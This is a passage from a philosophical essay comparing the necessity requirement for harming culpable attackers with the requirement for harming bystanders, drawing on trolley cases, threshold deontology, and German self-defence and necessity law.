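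Frowe would let the sacrifice vary. Defenders may heavily discount harm to a culpable attacker, but the discount shrinks as the attacker's responsibility does. Frowe tentatively suggests that, to avoid killing an attacker, a defender must accept any injury he would have to put up with if she were inflicting it directly and he could prevent it only by killing her. The twin may not kill Resident to stop her breaking his leg, so he must accept a broken leg to avoid killing her. He could kill a fully culpable attacker to prevent the same injury, so he need not accept it to spare such an attacker. If this is right, the sacrifice depends on how much the attacker's life weighs, so the claims about weight and sacrifice are not really separate.

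Fabre argues that responsibility matters even in ordinary rescues. Suppose that Albert has attacked nobody but is drowning because he recklessly swam in a stormy sea after Betty begged him not to. She can save him in two ways, one of which is easier on her but hurts him slightly more. Fabre thinks she may choose the easier way because he is responsible for the danger he is in. If Albert's recklessness makes a difference, an attacker's attempt at murder surely does too.

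Fabre also doubts that a duty of rescue can explain why Betty should not kill Albert in Two Options. If she kills him, it seems strained to say that her fault was failing to rescue him. It also seems incoherent to say that he has lost his right not to be killed by her but has a right that she rescue him by not killing him. Quong replies that a duty to rescue can give rise to a duty not to harm. A bodyguard who has agreed to protect a client even if he suffers great harm himself may not save himself by turning a trolley toward the client, though Quong thinks he might have been allowed to without the contract. Fabre answers that the contract creates two duties, one to protect the client and another, stricter than usual, not to harm him.

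Firth and Quong's original version is less vulnerable to this objection because it distinguishes a right to rescue from a right not to suffer avoidable harm. But Fabre thinks it begs the question of whether attackers forfeit the right not to suffer avoidable harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists David Clark's *The Demands of Necessity* (2023) among the criticisms of the humanitarian account.

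These objections give good reason to doubt a fixed limit, but they don't improve a culpable attacker's position. Frowe and Fabre both think his guilt reduces what he can ask of his victim, and neither gives a reason to think a bystander can ask for less. The claim about cost therefore holds for culpable attackers, whether or not it is separate from the claim about weight. It is weaker for someone like Resident, who can ask for nearly as much as a bystander.

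### Which alternatives count

A defender might have to consider some options for a bystander's sake that she could ignore for an attacker's, such as rescuing different people, leaving the rescue to someone else, or avoiding the situation in the first place.

Trolley Choice, a case of Frowe's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves a choice between rescuing two different groups of people. Trolley A is heading for five people and can be turned toward Workman, whom it will kill. Trolley B is heading for five other people and can be turned down an empty side track. A passer-by has time to turn only one of them. Intuitively, she may not turn trolley A, and the natural explanation is that she does not need to kill anyone to save five lives. But on the usual view, a test of necessity compares only different ways of saving the same people from the same threat. Turning trolley B does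 nothing for the people in front of trolley A, so killing Workman would count as necessary.

Contrary to the usual view, Kieran Oberman's *Killing and Rescuing* (2020) describes the aim of a rescue broadly, as saving a life or saving five lives, so that any equally good rescue counts as an alternative. The encyclopedia applies this to a case called Choice. Attacker is trying to kill Alice, and Defender can stop him only by killing him. Villain is trying to kill Vicky, and Defender can scare him off by making a loud noise. Defender has time to save only one of them. Killing Attacker is necessary for saving Alice but not for saving a life, because Defender could save Vicky instead without killing anyone.

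If Oberman is right, Defender should save Vicky, even though Attacker is liable to be killed. Other rescues would then count as alternatives to harming attackers as well as bystanders, so liability and lesser-evil justifications would have the same range of alternatives.

*Necessity and Other-Defence* defends the narrower view using a similar case, Trap Doors. Two victims are standing on trap doors above a crocodile swamp, and a different villain is about to pull the lever for each door. Rescuer can save one victim by killing his villain, or the other by breaking his villain's finger. According to the paper, Rescuer may flip a coin, because giving each innocent victim an equal chance matters more than reducing the harm to villains who are liable to it. Oberman does not think an equal chance justifies killing.

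Someone could accept the coin toss in Trap Doors but not in Trolley Choice. The difference in weight between the lives involved explains these verdicts better than a rule that other rescues count only when a bystander's life is at stake. In Trap Doors, fairness to the victims competes with the life of a would-be murderer, while in Trolley Choice it competes with Workman's life, which weighs far more. If turning trolley A would only bruise Workman, it would seem reasonable to toss a coin between the two groups of five, even though turning trolley B would still hurt nobody. But if the passer-by had to count every equally good rescue for a bystander's sake, even the bruise would be unnecessary.

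*Necessity and Other-Defence* is mainly about leaving a rescue to someone else. Suppose X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and Y can stop it by inflicting three. On an *agent-centred* view of necessity, X need only consider her own options, so she may inflict five. On the *target-centred* view that the paper defends, X must hold back if Y can and will act. The argument is that both justifications exist to prevent harm, not to punish, so it makes no difference who prevents it.

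Two of the paper's other crocodile cases can be compared directly:

- In one, Victim can save himself only by shooting Villain dead, but Rescuer is willing and able to stop Villain by breaking his finger.
- In the other, Victim can save himself by shoving Villain, who will knock over a bystander, and a crocodile will bite off two of her toes. Rescuer can push Villain away without touching her.

Victim must leave the rescue to Rescuer in both cases. Shoving Villain would be proportionate, because losing two toes is a much smaller harm than losing a life, but it would not be necessary. The paper suggests that it may be unnecessary even if Rescuer's method would cause a different bystander to lose one toe. So what other people will do affects both justifications.

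Victims rarely know whether help is coming, and on the paper's account they may act on their evidence. The extra risk a victim must take by waiting may depend on how serious the threat is and how badly defending himself would harm bystanders or, in some cases, the attacker. He may also have to try to persuade someone else to step in. For example, suppose a country could itself stop a rogue state only by a military intervention that would kill many innocent people. The intervention may be unnecessary if the country could get another to stop the rogue state by diplomatic pressure. A defender may well have to take more risk or trouble to avoid harming a bystander than to avoid harming an attacker, but that supports the claim about cost, not the claim about alternatives.

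The claim about alternatives looks strongest when the defender could have avoided the situation in the first place. In Dangerous Party, which Fabre takes from Quong, Betty knows that if she goes to a party, Albert will attack her and she will survive only by killing him. She could stay at home, but Quong thinks she may go. Otherwise, he argues, victims of domestic abuse would wrong their abusers by killing them in self-defence whenever they could have taken steps to avoid making them angry. Albert cannot demand that Betty stay away to save his life, because it is up to him whether he attacks her. Quong compares him to the kidnapper in G. A. Cohen's example who tells a child's parents that it is up to them whether the child dies.

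Now suppose that Betty could survive the attack only by doing something that also breaks another guest's leg. The guest has no control over whether Albert attacks, so she can reasonably ask Betty to stay at home. Once the attack begins, Betty may be justified in breaking the guest's leg to save her own life, but she could have avoided the situation by missing a party. The option of staying at home therefore seems relevant to whether harming the guest is necessary, even though it is not relevant to whether harming Albert is.

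But it can count for an attacker too. Fabre supposes that Albert attacks Betty only because he mistakes her for her twin sister, who has threatened to kill him. Quong's theory still treats Albert as liable. Yet Fabre thinks that if Betty knows about the mistake, goes to the party and kills him, she clearly wrongs him. So the original Albert's culpability, not his liability, prevents him from asking her to stay at home. The claim about alternatives separates culpable attackers from everyone else, rather than people who are liable from people who are not.

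Fabre adds that Quong's reasoning should also apply to Two Options. Albert can usually stop partway through an attack, so he is no more entitled to ask Betty to leave the party than to ask her not to come. Fabre concludes that Betty does not wrong him if she stays and kills him, but leaves open whether killing him would be justified, since an act can be wrong without wronging the person it harms.

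### Whom unnecessary harm wrongs

This distinction is central to a dispute between *internalists*, who think that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, and *externalists*, who think that an attacker can be. McMahan, the leading internalist, illustrates it with a case called Standing One's Ground. Threatener will culpably kill Victim unless she acts. She can retreat without risk or sacrifice and call the police, who will subdue him without hurting him, or she can stay and kill him. Both sides generally agree that she ought to retreat, but they disagree about whether she would wrong Threatener by killing him.

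McMahan thinks she would. For him, liability determines who should suffer a harm when someone has to. If Victim can retreat safely, nobody has to suffer, so there is nothing for Threatener to be liable to. McMahan also thinks that without this condition liability would be hard to distinguish from desert, which can be a reason to harm people even when it does no further good.

In another of McMahan's cases, Threatener is running at Victim with a meat cleaver, and she has one bullet. She can stop him by shooting him in one leg, or wait until his legs are in line and shoot him through both. Suppose instead that she has two bullets, stops him with the first and then shoots him in the other leg. The second shot clearly wrongs him, because he is no longer a threat. McMahan sees no important difference between firing that shot and timing a single bullet to hit both legs, so he thinks externalists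 cannot plausibly deny that the single bullet wrongs Threatener too.

Frowe defends a form of externalism. In one case, Murderer has chased Victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that Victim has a parachute as well as a gun. In Frowe's view, Victim does not wrong Murderer by shooting him instead of jumping, because Murderer is liable to any proportionate harm that would avert the threat, even if Victim has a less harmful way of averting it. There is a general moral requirement not to cause gratuitous harm, but Murderer has no more right than anyone else to complain if Victim ignores it. Frowe does require that the harm be capable of averting the threat. If a poisoner's victim has already swallowed a fatal dose, killing the poisoner would not be defensive, so the poisoner is not liable to be killed on grounds of defence.

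Frowe used to think that internalism gave luck too large a role. Murderer would keep his right to life if he happened to attack an expert parachutist but might lose it if he attacked a beginner. Frowe now finds this objection weak, because luck can only improve Murderer's position. He was trying to create a situation in which his victim had no escape, so he cannot complain that it is unfair to treat that situation as the starting point.

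In *Necessity and Liability*, Joseph Bowen (2016) objects that externalism makes attackers liable to gratuitous harm. People have a right against such harm, and losing it would serve no purpose. The objection is more convincing when the attacker is not culpable. If Victim could step off the porch but shoots Resident instead, Resident herself seems to have a complaint, not just the rest of the moral community.

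Firth and Quong's position lies between the two. They agree with externalists that Threatener has forfeited his right not to be killed. But because Victim could retreat without losing anything, killing him violates his humanitarian right and so wrongs him. Since the duty she breaches requires little sacrifice, he may use only limited force to resist her.

Frowe doubts that this limit would hold. Suppose a jogger refuses to pull a swimmer out of a river when he would risk only a sprained wrist. Further downstream, he can still save her, but only by risking a broken leg. Frowe thinks he now has to take that risk because he refused the smaller one. In the same way, a victim who refuses to spare her attacker when she could do so with little sacrifice might become liable to much more than a low degree of force.

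A comparison between Threatener and a bystander must involve an injury less serious than death, because killing a bystander to save one life would be disproportionate even if it were necessary. Suppose Victim can either retreat without any loss or stay and save herself in a way that breaks someone's wrist. If she could not retreat, she might be justified in breaking a bystander's wrist. Because she can retreat, breaking the bystander's wrist would violate the bystander's right, not merely infringe it. No one in this debate denies that this would wrong the bystander, who would therefore ordinarily be entitled to defend herself and claim compensation.

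The agreement does not extend to breaking Threatener's wrist. Frowe would say that this does not wrong him. For Firth and Quong, it wrongs him only if a broken wrist counts as a serious harm. On either view, unnecessary harm clearly wrongs a bystander more.

It is harder to defend on internalism, which implies that breaking the wrist wrongs both of them. Firth and Quong argue that internalists have to treat such wrongs as equal, since neither person is liable to the harm. McMahan replies that the same harm can wrong two people to different degrees even if neither is liable to it. Suppose one reckless driver veers off the road and kills a man who had chosen to sleep on the shoulder, while another kills a man walking well away from the road. Neither victim is liable, but McMahan thinks the sleeper is wronged less because he had taken a risk.

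McMahan also reports a common view that harming someone beyond what he is liable to wrongs him less than the same harm would wrong a person who is liable to none. Similarly, many people think it less bad to punish a criminal more than he deserves than to inflict the same punishment on someone who deserves none. The comparison fits Second Leg, where Threatener is liable to one wound and suffers two, but it less clearly fits Standing One's Ground, where he is not liable to any harm.

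Internalists also have to explain why Threatener may not kill Victim in self-defence. Bowen considers whether an attack threatens Victim's honour as well as her life, in which case defending her honour might justify harm that is not needed to save her. Bowen thinks this could justify breaking Threatener's leg but not killing him. Harm beyond that would still wrong him, so without further argument internalism would let him defend himself with a great deal of force.

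McMahan also argues that Threatener is more responsible than Victim for the fact that someone will be hurt. Threatener may injure Victim's hand by knocking the gun out of it, as long as this leaves him unable to attack her again. He may not kill her, and if she wounds him unnecessarily, she owes him only partial compensation. These restrictions depend on his responsibility, so none of them applies to a bystander. So in practice, internalists also give the bystander the stronger complaint.

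The contrast is clearest when unnecessary harm has some benefit. In Paraplegia, killing the slightly negligent threatener would remove the 0.1 percent risk of paralysis that the harmless defence leaves. McMahan doubts that this small gain in Victim's safety could make the threatener liable to be killed, but he does not rule it out. If Victim killed a bystander for the same benefit, nobody would doubt that she had wronged the bystander.

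The difference in wronging concerns what follows from failing the necessity test, so it does not make the test harder to pass. But it may affect what people should do when they are unsure whether a less harmful option would work. If wrongly hurting a bystander is a more serious wrong than wrongly hurting someone who is liable, a defender should need stronger evidence that the harm is necessary before inflicting it on a bystander.

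## How much good must be at stake before a bystander may be harmed

Harming a bystander may be wrong even when it is the only way to save someone, because too little good is at stake. Most people think Engineer may kill Workman to save five people, but almost nobody thinks she may kill him to save one. How much good must be at stake is a question for *deontological* theories, which prohibit some acts even when they would have the best results. Deontologists call these prohibitions *constraints*, and the usual example is the constraint against killing innocent people. Under *consequentialist* theories, whether an act is right depends only on its results.

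*Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, holds that a person may violate a moral constraint when enough is at stake. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, illustrates it with two cases. Janik can stop a series of nuclear devices from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing an innocent bystander who has the detonator inside him. Leona, a surgeon, can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Threshold deontologists think Janik may kill the bystander but Leona may not kill the healthy patient.

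### From absolute constraints to thresholds

Absolutists think that neither may kill. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and some philosophers still hold that certain constraints apply whatever the consequences. Robert Nozick was less sure. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as constraints on what anyone may do, but in a footnote he asked whether people may violate these constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

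Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, answered this question in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) summarises his view. Nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people. Moore's threshold is very high, and Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes his view that almost all, and perhaps all, of the decisions a security-service interrogator really faces fall short of it. Thomas Nagel suggests a lower threshold. He thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person deliberately unless that is the only way to prevent a very large evil, such as the deaths of fifty innocent people.

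Philosophers disagree about whether these views are still deontological. Shelly Kagan counts anyone who accepts some constraints as a deontologist, while Saul Smilansky thinks people who believe consequences can override constraints are pluralists. Cook thinks a theory is deontological only if its threshold is high. He would hesitate to use the term for a theory that gave constraints just four times the weight of consequences, but thinks Nagel's ratio of fifty to one is high enough.

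Thresholds may limit permissions as well as constraints. *Deontological Ethics*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Moore and his critic Larry Alexander, cites Moore and Samantha Brennan for the idea that a person's permission to put her own interests first ends when enough is at stake. McMahan accepts such a limit when he says that Workman may jam the switch to save himself, but not if too many people would die.

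Other philosophers think that thresholds suit some rights better than others. In *Torture, Necessity and Existential Politics*, Kutz argues that considerations of welfare can override property rights but not core human rights, his leading example being the right against torture. He acknowledges that moral principles have limits in a catastrophe, but he denies that necessity then justifies torture and thinks that treating it as a justification in advance leads to abuse. Kutz and Moore might agree about what people would do in an extreme emergency but disagree about whether those people could justify it to the person they tortured.

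### Fixed levels and ratios

Nagel's figure of fifty deaths can be understood in two ways. Suppose that an act saves *s* people and kills *d* bystanders.

- With a fixed level, the act is permissible only if *s* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the number of lives that must be at stake. For Nagel's figure, *T* is 50.
- With a ratio, the act is permissible only if *s* ≥ *k* × *d*, where *k* is the number of people the act must save for each person it kills. For Nagel's figure, *k* is 50.

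A fixed threshold of 50 lives saved and a ratio of 50 lives saved per person killed both require saving 50 people to justify killing one. They differ when killing two people would save 60, which meets the fixed threshold but falls short of the 100 that the ratio requires. Cook understands Nagel's figure as a ratio, 50:1 or 100:2. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* draws a similar distinction. On one view, reasons against harming people are always much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. On the other, constraints apply until the consequences reach some limit of badness, and consequentialist principles apply above it.

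The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a threshold may be the same for every constraint or may rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Cook expects most threshold deontologists to prefer a sliding threshold, since it seems permissible to tell a lie to save a few lives but not to commit a murder to save them. If the threshold never varied, fifty lives would have to be at stake before Engineer could bruise Workman's arm.

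Setting a separate level for each kind of wrong would solve that problem, but killing two people would still take no more to justify than killing one. A ratio can handle both if it compares amounts of harm instead of numbers of deaths. But a ratio would not require a catastrophe, which was the case that worried Nozick. If it applied to every kind of harm, preventing fifty bruises could justify inflicting one, just as preventing fifty deaths could justify one killing.

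Only some benefits count toward a threshold, whichever form it takes. According to Alexander's summary, Moore gives special importance to averting horrible consequences, as opposed to making already comfortable people better off. Hurka defends a similar restriction for war in *Proportionality and Necessity*. Pleasing soldiers who are bored with training, or ending a recession, cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate, though damage to the world economy does count against a war. Hurka does count some economic benefits if they result from achieving the war's just cause. If Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, the economic harm prevented by expelling him would have strengthened the case for war.

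It is also unclear whether many small benefits can add up to a reason for killing someone. Few people would kill an innocent person to cure a million headaches. John Taurek argued in 1977 that harms to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. If he was right, a threshold could not be a number of lives. But as Alexander and Moore point out, if deaths do not add up, Engineer has no more reason to save the five than to save Workman. There would also be no reason against turning a trolley away from one person and toward five. Most deontologists therefore think that numbers matter when lives are at stake, even if headaches can never outweigh a death.

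### Harming as a means and as a side effect

Five deaths are not a catastrophe of the scale Moore has in mind, yet most people think Engineer may turn the trolley. Leona could also save five people by killing one, but almost everyone thinks that doing so would be wrong. So whether killing a bystander is permissible depends on more than how many people would be killed and how many saved.

One explanation is that Leona would kill her patient as a means of saving the others, whereas Workman's death would be a side effect of saving the five. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes the two by whether the others could still be saved if the victim were not there. Turning the trolley would save the five even if Workman were not on the side track, but without the healthy patient Leona would have no organs to transplant. The victim is likewise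 needed when the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man in front of it, which most people also condemn.

Philosophers who think this difference is fundamental, including Frances Kamm and Warren Quinn, believe that people have a right not to be used for others' benefit without their consent. On this view, the dying patients have no claim to a rescue that depends on somebody else's body. Saving the five people on the track requires nothing that belongs to Workman, although it will kill him. Victim likewise does not use Attacker by killing him in self-defence, since Victim would have been just as safe if Attacker had not existed.

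Other deontologists focus on what the agent intends. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic moral theology, it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. The two accounts usually agree, but they disagree if Engineer hates Workman and turns the trolley in order to kill him, knowing that this will also save the five. She intends his death but doesn't use him to save anyone. Her motive matters a good deal when we judge her character, but it is harder to see how it gives Workman a stronger right that she leave the switch alone. The account based on using people therefore seems better as a theory of what bystanders can demand.

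Taken alone, however, that account protects Workman too little. If the only constraint were a ban on using people, consequentialist reasoning would govern side effects, and Engineer could kill Workman to save just two people. This ignores the right that Workman keeps, which is supposed to explain why killing Workman requires a much larger benefit. A more plausible theory would set a higher threshold for harming people as a means than for harming them as a side effect. For example, it might require saving five people for each bystander killed as a side effect and fifty for each one killed as a means. These figures only match Trolley and Nagel's remark about deliberate killing, and neither account shows that they are correct.

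Even the higher threshold might vary. If everyone in a lifeboat will die unless they kill and eat one of them, killing him only hastens his death. Some deontologists think this makes the killing permissible, but those who object to using people disagree, because the others would survive by consuming his body.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander's best-known objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives would justify torturing an innocent person, why wouldn't 900 be enough, and why not require 2,000? Cook responds by setting thresholds through a "democratic" appeal to people's moral intuitions. That might give a number, but it would not explain why it is right. Moore and Nagel both have careful intuitions about killing and torture, but their thresholds seem to be far apart.

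A better reply is that a threshold can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is. Nobody knows how many stones make a heap, but two stones are not a heap and ten thousand piled together are. Similarly, we can be confident about the cases of Leona and Janik without knowing where the threshold lies between them.

Alexander's deeper worry, as Moore (2018) describes it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, is that thresholds are "alien additions" to deontology, there only to save it from counterexamples. Moore replies that this depends on how deontologists settle conflicts between duties, which they already need some way of doing. If the more stringent duty prevails, and a duty to rescue becomes more stringent as the number of people in danger grows, a threshold is the point at which the duty to rescue outweighs the duty not to kill. That makes thresholds less of an afterthought,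 although it requires a duty to rescue that can eventually compete with a duty not to kill.

Thresholds also seem to have strange results in cases just below them. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and a bomb threatens 999 people, whom Janik can save only by killing a bystander. Alexander points out that it may then be permissible to pull one more person into danger to reach the threshold, and kill the bystander to save them all.

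Cook thinks threshold deontologists can explain such results away. One way is to compare Janik's whole plan with leaving everyone alone. The thousandth person was safe until Janik endangered her, so his plan saves only 999 people who would otherwise have died, which is below the threshold. This reply assumes that the threshold applies to the number of people the plan saves who would have died without it, rather than the number at risk when Janik kills.

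That way of counting has an awkward result of its own. Suppose that the bomb threatens 1,000 people, and that Janik can either kill the bystander and save them all or pull one of them to safety without hurting anyone. Killing the bystander would save only 999 more people than the harmless rescue, which is one too few to justify it. Janik must therefore let 999 people die, though he would have been permitted to save them if the harmless rescue had been impossible. This problem arises because the threshold is sharp. It is less troubling if the reasons for killing grow gradually stronger as the numbers rise, but killing must still become permissible at some point.

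Alexander and Moore raise another difficulty, this one for sliding thresholds. The condition *s* ≥ *k* × *d* means that *s* − *k* × *d* must not be negative. A consequentialist who counted each death she caused *k* times as heavily as each death she prevented would reach the same verdicts. Amartya Sen developed a form of consequentialism that can give an agent's own acts this extra weight. So a sliding threshold may be consequentialism with unusual weights. A deontologist can answer that two theories may permit the same acts for different reasons, and that Workman has a right only under the deontological theory.

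### From a threshold to a stricter necessity test

Writing the ratio as a weight also shows how a threshold can make necessity stricter for bystanders. Suppose, for illustration, that a bystander's death counts five times as much as the death of someone the agent could save. Option X kills one bystander and saves ten people, while option Y kills nobody and saves seven. X passes on its own because it saves more than five people. But it saves only three more than Y, which is fewer than the five needed to outweigh the bystander's death, so X is unnecessary.

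Now suppose that X kills a liable attacker instead, and that his death counts only one fifth as much as the death of someone the agent could save. X still saves three more people than Y, and three is far more than one fifth, so X passes both tests. Nothing has changed except the weight of the death. In general, X passes against Y only if

(people saved by X − people saved by Y) ≥ *k* × (people killed by X − people killed by Y).

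This is Lazar's marginal comparison with the threshold ratio as the weight. With these numbers, killing the bystander is ruled out if a harmless alternative would save at least six of the ten people, while killing the attacker is ruled out only if a harmless alternative would save all ten. An agent may therefore have to let as many as four people die to avoid killing a bystander, but need not let anyone die to avoid killing the attacker.

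The difference between means and side effects matters here too. Suppose the ratio is fifty for killing someone as a means and five for killing someone as a side effect. One plan kills a bystander as a means and saves 60 people, while another kills a bystander as a side effect and saves 20. Each plan is acceptable if the only alternative is to do nothing. But the first plan saves only 40 more people than the second and adds 45 to the weighted harm, so it is unnecessary. The agent should choose the second plan, even though it kills as many bystanders and saves fewer people.

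None of this follows from the threshold alone. Someone could compare each option with doing nothing, use the ratio only to decide which options are permissible, and then choose the permissible one that saves the most lives overall. They would choose X, which saves ten people and kills one. To rule out X, we have to assume that the constraint against killing still applies after the threshold has been reached.

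Johnson defends that assumption in reply to another of Alexander's complaints, that threshold deontology treats people as "expendable resources once the threshold is reached". She compares two people who are each morally required to save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik kills a bystander to stop a bomb that would have killed 10,001 people. We admire Claudia if she is proud and excited, but something is wrong with Janik if he feels the same way.

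Johnson thinks Janik should feel *tragic-remorse*, Stephen de Wijze's name for a mixture of guilt, shame, pride and anguish that suits people who had to do something terrible. De Wijze thinks such people act wrongly in order to do right. Johnson denies that Janik acts wrongly, but she thinks that by feeling remorse he acknowledges a constraint he has justifiably infringed, and that he may owe some kind of reparation.

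A consequentialist could reply that feeling bad about killing is useful, whether or not a constraint still applies. Even if Johnson is right, what Janik should feel afterwards does not show how he should choose between two ways of stopping the bomb. But if the constraint applies while he is choosing, he plausibly needs a justification for the killing itself, not just for a plan that includes it. Johnson also reserves tragic-remorse for acts that are morally necessary. If Janik could have saved nearly as many people without killing anyone, ordinary remorse would seem more fitting.

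### What happens above a fixed level

The answer matters much more when the level is fixed. Suppose the level is 1,000 lives. Option X kills one bystander and saves 1,203 people, and option Y kills nobody and saves 1,200. If the constraint stops applying above the level, X is better, because it saves three more people and kills only one. If the extra lives X saves must themselves reach the level, X is forbidden, because there are only three.

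Alexander and Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say it is uncertain how to reason above a threshold. One might use ordinary consequentialist calculation, a sum that gives extra weight to what the agent does, or something else. If each person killed counts as five, the second method also rules out X, but it would allow X if X saved ten more people than Y. The table below compares these methods with a requirement that the extra lives saved reach the threshold, for an option that kills one bystander and an alternative that saves 1,200 people harmlessly.

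| Extra people saved by killing one | Constraint lapses | Killing counts five times | Extra lives must reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |
| 10 | Kill | Kill | Do not kill |
| 1,000 | Kill | Kill | May kill |

Some definitions suggest that the constraint lapses. Alexander says that consequentialist principles override deontological ones "at a certain number of lives at risk", and more than 1,000 lives are at risk whichever option the agent chooses. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a threshold constraint as a ban on certain acts that holds only up to a threshold, so no constraint seems to apply above it.

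But threshold deontologists usually describe cases in which killing is the only way to avert the disaster. Nagel says so explicitly. Cook presents threshold deontology as an answer to absolutism, which would allow a catastrophe even if breaking a constraint were the only way to prevent it. Janik can deactivate the bomb only by killing the bystander. In the choice between X and Y, Y also averts the catastrophe, so killing is necessary only to save three more people, and all these writers would think three too few to justify it.

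Moore compares a threshold to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water rises behind the dam without effect until it spills over the top. The dam is still standing when water flows over it, which fits Johnson's view better than Alexander's. But the image leaves open what the water represents. In the choice between X and Y, the water is well over the top if it represents everyone at risk, but it has barely begun to rise if it represents the people who will die because the agent refuses to kill.

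There is good reason to prefer the second interpretation, whatever Moore intended. Suppose the agent has two switches. The first saves 1,200 people without hurting anyone, and the second saves three more by killing a bystander. Once she has pressed the first, no threshold deontologist who sets the threshold at 1,000 lives would let her press the second. It should make no difference if an engineer adds a switch that triggers both, as long as she can still press the first alone. The 1,200 people will be safe either way, so their rescue cannot be a reason to kill the bystander.

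The texts give less guidance when every way of averting a catastrophe kills someone. Suppose one option kills one bystander and saves 1,200 people, while another saves 1,203 but kills a second bystander as well as the first. Killing someone is the only way to avert the catastrophe, so the case meets Nagel's condition. Yet the second bystander can make the same complaint as before, that the agent could save 1,200 people without killing her. If her right still holds, killing her needs a separate justification, and saving three more people is not enough.

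Requiring the extra lives saved to reach a fixed level can also give inconsistent results. Suppose that an agent can do nothing, kill one person and save 600, or kill two and save 1,200. Killing one is not allowed, because 600 is short of the required 1,000. Killing two meets the requirement compared with doing nothing, but not compared with killing one, because it saves only 600 more. If every comparison counts, she must do nothing and let 1,200 people die, partly because she could have killed one instead, which she was not allowed to do anyway.

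*Proportionality and Necessity* suggests a solution. Hurka argues that we should not compare a war with other wrongful acts when deciding whether it is proportionate. Otherwise a country could justify a terrible war over a trivial cause by saying it would have fought a worse one instead. If the necessity test also ignores wrongful alternatives, it no longer considers killing one person as an alternative to killing two, so killing two becomes permissible. But then the agent may kill two people to save 1,200 and may not kill one to save 600, although both options save 600 people for each person killed. Someone who thinks only catastrophes can justify killing might accept this.

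The other solution is to require saving 1,000 extra lives for each extra person killed. Killing one and killing two then both fail the test, and the comparisons no longer conflict. But this replaces the fixed level with a ratio of 1,000 to one, which would forbid Engineer to turn the trolley unless a much lower ratio applied to side effects.

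## How the law separates self-defence from necessity

Many legislators have written one rule for harming an aggressor and a stricter one for harming somebody else, though they rarely give a number for how much good would justify injuring an uninvolved person. Courts have had to decide how far each rule goes. Germany is the clearest example, because both its Criminal Code and its Civil Code contain such a pair of rules.

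### Attackers and others in the German Criminal Code

Section 32 of the Criminal Code, on self-defence, permits any defensive action "necessary to avert an imminent unlawful attack on oneself or another", as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Self-defence*. Section 34, on necessity, applies when a person commits what would otherwise be an offence to avert a danger to herself or someone else. Under the wording in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, she acts lawfully only if the danger "cannot otherwise be averted" and the interest she protects "substantially outweighs the one interfered with". Her act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger.

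Section 32 does not require such weighing. Suppose a thief grabs Victim's bag, and she can keep it only by breaking his wrist. In principle, section 32 lets her do so, although a wrist matters more than a bag. If she could keep the bag only by breaking a bystander's wrist, section 34 would forbid it.

The two sections also differ on retreat. A person who can run away from a danger can avert it without hurting anyone, so section 34 does not let her injure someone instead. Under section 32, a person facing an unlawful attack usually need not run. The German maxim is that right need not yield to wrong. German lawyers give "necessary" in section 32 much the same meaning as it has in the older philosophical definition. A defender must choose the mildest of the equally reliable methods, but she does not have to use a less reliable one to spare the attacker.

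Self-defence still has limits. The German text requires the act to be *geboten*, roughly "called for", a word that the translation omits. Courts use this requirement to rule out grossly excessive force, such as shooting someone who is stealing fruit. They also use it to require defenders to avoid or retreat from attacks by small children and people with serious mental illness where they can. Whether defenders may stand their ground therefore depends partly on how responsible the attacker is, which fits Frowe's and Fabre's view of what attackers can ask of their victims. Under section 33, a person who exceeds the limits of self-defence out of confusion, fear or terror is not criminally liable.

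Section 32 permits self-defence only against unlawful attacks, and an act that satisfies section 34 is not unlawful. Someone harmed under section 34 therefore has no right of self-defence, whereas Steinhoff thinks the villagers threatened by the tactical bombers do have one. Workman, however, could defend himself against Engineer. On the prevailing interpretation, five lives do not outweigh one under section 34, so turning the trolley would be unlawful.

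Engineer might still escape punishment. Section 35 of the *German Criminal Code* (official translation, Gesetze im Internet) excuses some people who act unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. Engineer does not qualify because the five are strangers to her, but many German scholars would excuse her on grounds not written in the code.

### Dangerous property and uninvolved property

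Attackers are usually to blame, so blame alone might explain why section 32 is more permissive than section 34. The Civil Code provides a better test of this explanation, because it distinguishes between two property owners who may both be blameless.

Under section 228, in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), a person may damage or destroy the thing that creates a danger if nothing milder would avert the danger and the loss is "not out of proportion to the danger". Section 904, in Gesetze im Internet's *German Civil Code*, covers property that has nothing to do with the danger. Its owner must put up with interference that is necessary to avert a present danger if the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the owner's loss.

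Suppose a neighbour's dog is about to tear up a coat worth 300 euros. Driving the dog off would injure it and cost the neighbour 400 euros in vet's bills. That is more than the coat is worth but probably not out of proportion to it, so section 228 would allow driving the dog off. You could also save the coat by distracting the dog with a stranger's handbag, which is worth 200 euros and which the dog would ruin. Section 904 would not allow this, since 300 euros is not disproportionately more than 200. Section 228 allows the act unless the harm done is far greater than the harm prevented, whereas section 904 requires the harm prevented to be far greater than the harm done.

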